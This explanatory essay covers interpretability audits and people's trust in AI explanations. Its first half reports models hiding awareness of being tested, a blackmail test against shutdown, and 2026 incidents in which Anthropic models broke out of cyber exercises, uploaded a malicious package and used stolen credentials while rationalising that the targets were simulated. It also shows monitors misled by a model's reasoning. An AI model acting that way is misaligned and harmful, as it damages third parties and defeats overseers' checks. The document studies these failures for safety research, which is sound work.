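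They found unspoken awareness of being tested 16% of the time on tests of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, 26% on a standard coding benchmark, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model's output never mentioned a test. *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of Anthropic's published safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of about 6.5% of turns in that model's audit.

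These figures depend on the number of tokens sampled, so they are better for comparing tests than as absolute rates. The method can also miss awareness that the model states in its response. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model expressed it, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

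To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, a developer can suppress it:

1. Build a steering vector from a prompt that says the model is being tested and a matching prompt that does not.
2. Run the safety tests normally, and again while subtracting the vector.
3. Check that signs of awareness have decreased and that the answers are still coherent.
4. Repeat the tests with random vectors of the same length.
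5. Compare the rates of misbehaviour.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the pragmatic approach to interpretability, calls the 8% rate of misaligned behaviour that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed when its awareness of being tested was suppressed more believable than its original 0%. The 8% result is good evidence against relying on the 0%, but it may not be the rate in real use, since steering can put a model into states it would not reach on its own. Random vectors help show whether any disturbance of that size would increase misbehaviour, but not whether this particular vector does something besides reducing awareness.

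The third step used to depend on what the model wrote. With Opus 4.6, the researchers could also use an NLA. They suppressed the model's awareness of being tested with increasing strength on nine alignment tests. The model showed almost no awareness to begin with on six of them, and on the other three both spoken and unspoken awareness decreased steadily. However, the steering vector and the NLA both work on the model's activations. If the model also represents its suspicion in some other way, steering might remove the part that the NLA detects and leave the rest.

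Rewriting the tests to be more realistic avoids this problem because it does not edit the activations. For example, the researchers turned an exam question about an unknown chemical into a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. Across 11 evaluations, unspoken awareness was the same or lower after rewriting, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. If misbehaviour rises under both methods, a developer has a stronger reason to think awareness was suppressing it.

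### Why Anthropic's models attacked real systems

A safety case also has to cover what goes wrong after the audit. In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' task was to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computers. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

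In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its first account, in July, Anthropic attributed three incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in its September alignment assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written.

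The September investigation relied heavily on *resampling*. The researchers returned to a point in the original run, changed what the model could see, and let it continue many times.

| Model | Change to the run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the target is real | Says it may be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but still acts outside its test environment in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host is live on the public internet | Never uploads the package by the original route |
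| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target is an established business | Engages with the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

These are effect claims, and the experiments support them well. The experiments suggest that Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, since it had already written that the target was real. Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain. Ordinary signs that the situation was real changed what it wrote but not what it did, which counts against the idea that it was simply mistaken. But it acted differently when the evidence was unambiguous, so its view of the situation had some influence on what it did.

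Other evidence suggests that Mythos 5 reasoned towards a convenient conclusion. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly made that judgement for only 1% of its actions. It also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described their question as private (27% compared with 13%). Persistence seems to have mattered too, since a reminder about the limits of the task stopped the model in 90% of runs if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

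The interpretability evidence was weaker. Among 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, NLA descriptions suggested that it was real in 44 (19%). Of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions where the model denied doing harm, 103 (4%) had descriptions that consistently mentioned rationalisation. Anthropic points out that a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe what the model was writing. The 19% could likewise reflect real web pages in the input rather than an unspoken belief. Running the same analysis on an exercise that really was simulated would show how often NLA descriptions wrongly suggest that an environment is real.

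Anthropic found no single root cause in training. However, giving a partly trained version of Mythos 5 more exercises in respecting limits lowered its average score for biased reasoning to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the finished model. This is good evidence that such training helps. Anthropic thinks the lack of it probably contributed to the incident, but this result does not establish that it was the cause.

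The incidents also show how much an audit can miss. Anthropic found no sign that the models had aims beyond their assigned tasks or tried to conceal what they did, so this behaviour should have been easier to detect than a hidden aim. Yet the audit before release did not reveal it. The audit included no exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed evidence about whether it was real. When Anthropic later built simulated exercises of this kind, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. An audit's detection rate therefore depends on whether the auditors think to test the right situation, as well as on the quality of their tools.

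### Finding an aim, ruling one out and explaining an incident

A developer may want to claim that an audit found a dangerous aim, that no such aim exists, or that an incident had a particular cause. An explanation of the model must meet different requirements to support each claim.

One explanation is enough to support a claim that an audit found a dangerous aim, if it makes a risky prediction that comes true. The explanation doesn't have to be unique, and the developer doesn't have to survey all the alternatives. Auditors of the model that exploits reward models might wonder whether it has a common aim or 47 separate habits. Only a common aim would lead them to expect it to act on biases that it had read about but never practised, and Marks and colleagues found that it did. Auditors could still disagree about which components represent the aim, but this would not be a reason to release the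 model.

To claim that a model has no dangerous aim, a safety case must rule out every explanation of the model's behaviour that includes one. The developer doesn't need to know which harmless explanation is right, but agreement among the explanations found so far isn't enough. Ten auditors might each trace the model's good behaviour to a different harmless circuit, and all ten could have missed a part that activates only outside tests. In practice, a safety case can only make this claim with some probability, which again raises the problem that the detection rate is unknown.

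The claim that **a particular cause led to an incident** is justified only if every explanation that fits the evidence gives the same cause, because the remedy depends on the cause. If Mythos 5 was honestly mistaken, clearer information about its surroundings would have prevented the attack. If it was looking for excuses, it needed different training. If it was continuing what it had already started, regular reminders might have helped. The experiments support a mixture of these, and Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. A narrower and safer claim is that telling the model plainly, at the right moment, that the host was real would probably have stopped the upload by that route, since this holds under all three explanations.

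### Whether interpretability can reliably find deception

Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) challenges the hope that interpretability could support strong claims that a model has no hidden dangerous aim. Nanda, who once shared that hope, thinks its supporters apply a double standard, because they rightly point out that a deceptive model can pass behavioural tests but overlook equally deep problems with interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers have no ground truth to check the results against. Showing that a model contains no circuit for deception is also extremely hard, because researchers could always have missed one.

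In reply to Nanda, one commenter suggests that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another commenter answers that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that they cover. NLAs have since explained 60–80% of the variance in activations at one layer, but that doesn't mean researchers understand 60–80% of the model. Nanda adds that a reconstruction can carry over information that nobody has understood, so even a very accurate one might include the deception.

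His argument is strongest against a safety case that depends on interpretability alone. He says he cannot predict how large numbers of AI researchers might affect the field. For now, he recommends combining many imperfect methods. Interpretability can add a signal whose errors are partly independent of the other methods' errors.

The incident with Mythos 5 shows why independence matters. One of Anthropic's monitors read the model's written reasoning along with its actions, and would have flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Several monitors that all rely on the model's account would tend to fail together.

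Suppose tests of behaviour find 75% of hidden aims, and an interpretability tool finds 15%. The benefit of adding the tool depends on which aims it finds:

| Aims found by the interpretability tool | Probability of a hidden aim after both come back clean |
|---|---|
| Only aims that the behavioural tests also find | 1.3% |
| Aims unrelated to the ones the tests find | 1.1% |
| Only aims that the tests miss | 0.5% |

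A commenter on Nanda's essay gives a reason to hope for the last row. Developers train models heavily to sound friendly and harmless, and this training acts more directly on what models write than on their internal states. But the two methods can fail together. If a model recognises a test and behaves well, the computation that would lead to harm may never happen, and the interpretability tool will have nothing to detect.

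A developer can measure the overlap between behavioural tests and an interpretability tool by planting aims in several models, setting aside the models whose aims the tests detect, and trying the tool on the rest. The tool's success rate on those remaining models shows how much it adds for planted aims of that kind, and a safety case should report that rate alongside the tool's overall success rate.

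## Giving people grounds to trust a model

Specialists write safety cases for other specialists, and most people who depend on a model will never read one. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice, or a customer whose loan application a model rejects, may still want an explanation. Explanations often make people trust a model more, whether or not they give good grounds for trust.

### Felt trust and warranted trust

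*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that people would trust the model less if someone made it less trustworthy.

Suppose the staff of a clinic trust a diagnostic model because they check its diagnoses against later test results. If the model got worse, they would notice and trust it less, so their trust is warranted. If they instead trusted it because it writes in a confident tone, they would go on trusting a worse model that wrote the same way, so their trust would be unwarranted even if the present model is excellent. Likewise, distrust is warranted only if it results from the model's failings.

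An explanation gives people grounds to trust a model only if a less trustworthy model would have had a less convincing explanation. What the explanation has to contain depends on who is asked to trust the model.

| Who is asked to trust | What they want to know | What an explanation should supply |
|---|---|---|
| A user | Which of the model's answers are right | A way to predict when the model will be wrong |
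| A person affected by a decision | Whether the decision was correct and fair | A reason that they can contest |
| A regulator | Whether a company broke a rule | The factors that mattered, and who is responsible for using them |
| A developer | How the model will behave after release | Predictions about new situations |

Kästner and Crook similarly hold that how opaque a system is depends on a person's interests and what they already know. A circuit diagram might help a developer but be of no use to a rejected applicant.

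### Explanations also increase agreement with wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how explanations affect users. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented language model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

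These explanations gave facts supporting the answer, as chatbots' explanations usually do, but did not describe how the model reached it. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to explanations in general, but doesn't test whether mechanistic ones would help.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
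| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is the average of participants' accuracy on right and wrong answers. Wrong answers were popular because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right.)

Explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. They also made participants more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, the share who would have asked one fell from 65% to 28%. This trust was largely unwarranted, since participants still agreed with wrong answers that had explanations more often than with right ones. They agreed more often with right answers than with wrong ones only when sources were present.

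Even so, participants with explanations did slightly better overall than those who saw only an answer. Explanations added 11 percentage points to agreement with right answers and 4.6 points to agreement with wrong ones. If a model is right in a share c of cases, they improve users' average accuracy when

11c > 4.6(1 − c)

which means when c is above about 30%. This is a rough figure, because Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. But it shows why a company might see better results after adding explanations even though users have become no better at spotting mistakes. The benefit comes from the model being right often enough, and users would defer just as readily to a worse model.

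Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open any. This difference may not be entirely due to reading the sources, because more careful people may have been more likely to open them. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of links from chatbots.

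The main result had already appeared in many earlier studies, which Kim and colleagues cite. In these studies, mostly of simpler AI systems, explanations led people to rely on a system even when it was wrong.

### When explanation methods disagree

Professionals have a different problem, because they often have several explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), all of whom used methods that score how much each input contributed to a prediction. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed.

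To measure disagreement, the researchers compared the k most important inputs according to each method:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both lists) / k

If two lists of five inputs share three, their feature agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure, *rank agreement*, counts only inputs in the same position in both lists. The researchers compared six methods on several models and four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders.

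Some of these disagreements may be harmless because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model's score is 3a + b, and an applicant has a = 1 and b = 10. The *gradient* method measures how much the score would change if an input rose slightly, so it ranks a first (3 against 1). The *gradient times input* method multiplies that result by the input's value, so it ranks b first (10 against 3), and both rankings are correct. Krishna and colleagues found that these two methods consistently disagreed on the defendant data. Practitioners should use gradient to learn what would change the score, and gradient times input to learn what the score is made up of.

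However, few practitioners resolved disagreements in such a principled way. When the researchers showed them pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. One data scientist described two explanations of a refused loan. In the first, a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the second it counted against it. They would have trusted the prediction only with the first. But anyone who always picks the explanation that makes the model look sensible will trust a bad model as readily as a good one.

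*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This could spare practitioners some arbitrary choices. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement that developers trained for is weaker evidence than agreement that arises without such training.

### One refused loan, two explanations

A hypothetical lender uses a model that looks at whether an applicant's income is high or low and whether their postcode is in the north or south of a city. The model refuses anyone who has a low income or lives in the south. Nobody at the lender knows this rule, and two analysts try to explain the model from its decisions on 1,000 past applicants. One concludes that it refuses people with low incomes, and the other that it refuses people in the south.

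| Applicants | Number | Model's decision | "Income" predicts | "Postcode" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, north | 580 | approve | approve | approve |
| High income, south | 20 | refuse | approve | refuse |
| Low income, north | 20 | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Low income, south | 380 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Each explanation matches the model on 980 of the 1,000 applicants, and each predicts 400 refusals when there were actually 420.

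A manager who only wants to forecast how many loans the lender will make next month has no reason to prefer either explanation, as long as the applicants stay much the same. The choice would matter if new flats in the south attracted wealthier residents. If 200 of the next 1,000 applicants were high-income southerners and still only 20 were low-income northerners, "income" would be right 80% of the time and "postcode" 98%.

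The applicant has more at stake. Ana was refused a loan, and either her low income or her home in the south would have been enough for the refusal. The refusal is overdetermined, like the death of the victim hit by two bullets. If the lender tells her only about her income, she may spend a year finding a better-paid job and be refused again. If it tells her only about her postcode, she may move house, with the same result. She needs to hear both reasons, especially if she wants to argue that the lender should not have considered where she lives.

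A regulator may be most concerned about the 20 high-income southerners. If most people in the south belong to one ethnic group, refusing people for living there could be discrimination, and the "income" explanation would hide it. A lender who knew this could publish that explanation and truthfully report that it matches 98% of decisions. Researchers call this *fairwashing*. Krishna and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that common explanation methods are prone to it. In one of these studies, Lakkaraju and Bastani investigated whether misleading explanations could fool domain experts into deploying racially biased models.

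Anyone who can run the model can test the competing explanations. If the regulator changes only the postcodes on the 20 applications to northern ones and resubmits them, the model approves all of them, which shows that postcode matters. Resubmitting Ana's application with a higher income, then with a northern postcode, then with both, shows that the model approves it only when both change. These experiments establish effect claims about the model's inputs. Many different circuits could apply the same rule, but neither Ana nor the regulator needs to know which one does.

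Showing that a model does *not* use postcode would be harder. If the lender removed the postcode field, a model with more inputs might infer the area from something else, such as the branch where the person applied. The regulator would have to rule out every such substitute, as with any exclusion claim.

### Legal rights to an explanation

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in Ana's position some rights. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided her case in 2025. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, says she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision.

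The full judgment, available from the legal database BAILII, defines this as an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so an account that merely fits the results isn't enough. Dun & Bradstreet had sent the woman a score showing very good credit standing, although the real assessment had led to her being refused. The court held that the company had to explain how it reached the real result.

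But the court held that neither a mathematical formula nor a list of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a company could instead say how much different personal data would have changed the result, which the company can find out by rerunning the model. In Ana's case, changing either fact alone would not change the result, so a lender that tested one fact at a time might conclude that neither mattered. It would also have to test combinations.

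If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or the supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an earlier ruling held that a credit score can count as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A credit-scoring firm therefore can't always avoid the duty just because another company made the final decision.

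The EU's AI Act adds a broader right. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the current text, under which a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation using the system has to provide them. The right applies if:

- the organisation based its decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, with one category excepted
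- the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights
- no other EU law already provides the same right.

Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help Ana even if an employee had made the final decision using the model's output. It also doesn't mention circuits, algorithms or a unique explanation. The main elements of the decision would presumably be Ana's income and her postcode, and a letter that mentioned only one would be incomplete. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions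 effectively, though Article 86 does not itself say so.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026. They postpone the Act's rules for classifying and running listed high-risk systems, including credit scoring, until 2 December 2027. They do not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, but that article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are not yet in force. A lender could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

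Some systems may stay outside the Act for much longer. High-risk systems already in use before the new date will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Before the amendments passed, Soares (2026) warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some sensitive systems could permanently escape oversight. If Ana's lender keeps its current model, she may have to rely on the GDPR.

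US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The commentary also lets lenders choose between methods of selecting reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average among all applicants. Suppose someone scores 20 points for income and 10 for length of residence:

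| Comparison group | Average for income | Average for residence | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who just passed | 30 | 15 | Income (10 points) |
| All applicants | 32 | 25 | Residence (15 points) |

The lender could therefore give either factor as the main reason and still be following an approved method. The choice matters less if the lender lists both, and the commentary suggests that up to four reasons can be helpful.

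US rules have recently become less demanding in other ways. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), its guidance on giving reasons for refusals when a complex algorithm makes them hard to identify. Since 21 July 2026, the main fair-lending regulation has also no longer included the "effects test", under which a policy could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, whatever the lender intended (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). A regulator relying on that regulation may now need to know why the lender used postcodes, and resubmitting applications cannot establish that. The National Fair Housing Alliance is challenging the change in court (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

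### Whether several explanations weaken trust

If a lender tells Ana that two explanations fit its model equally well, she may reasonably wonder whether the lender understands the model at all. Méloux and colleagues describe psychological research in which people prefer a single coherent explanation and want a definite conclusion. Incompatible explanations leave them feeling they have not understood. Having several explanations also lets a company publish the most flattering one.

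The case for disclosure is that an explanation shown alone can create more trust than the evidence supports. Méloux and colleagues also point to a tradition in the philosophy of science that accepts several explanations of the same thing when they serve different purposes. The two analysts' explanations can't both be complete, but comparing them is useful. They agree on 960 of the 1,000 applicants, and a regulator should investigate the other 40 first.

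Kim and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect support for disclosure. When Theta's explanations contradicted themselves, as a few did, participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent. The contradictions apparently made people more careful. But no right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the researchers couldn't tell whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers. They also didn't test what happens when a company openly presents two rival explanations.

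Disclosure seems the better policy, provided the company says what the disagreement affects. The company could tell Ana, "Our explanations differ about which neurons are involved, but they all show that your income and postcode mattered," which is information she can use. If the explanations differ about whether her postcode mattered, the company should say that it does not know and test the model before giving her a reason.

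### Trust based on a record of reliable behaviour

A long record of being right can also give people good grounds to trust a model that nobody can explain. Such a record can satisfy the causal definition of warranted trust, since a worse model would have a worse record. Kästner and Crook, citing the philosophers Durán and Jongsma, describe rigorous testing before release as one way to make a system safe.

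A model's track record is better evidence against frequent mistakes than against rare ones. If later checks found no mistakes in 3,000 decisions, the error rate is almost certainly below 1%, but a model that is wrong once in 10,000 decisions would have a 74% chance of producing the same record. The record also covers only the kinds of cases the model has already handled.

For many users, a model's record of accurate predictions is a better reason to trust it than an explanation. A manager who forecasts loan numbers can compare each month's forecast with the result and needs no other evidence until the applicants change. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment, however, saw an explanation but no record of how often Theta had been right.

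A record is less useful to Ana. Even if the lender's model were right 99% of the time, she could be in the other 1%, and the record gives her no grounds to contest the decision. The record also shows only which borrowers failed to repay, not which rejected applicants would have repaid if they had received a loan. The model could therefore wrongly refuse thousands of people without any of those mistakes appearing in the record. To check for this, the lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects and see how many repay, though it would lose money on some of those loans.
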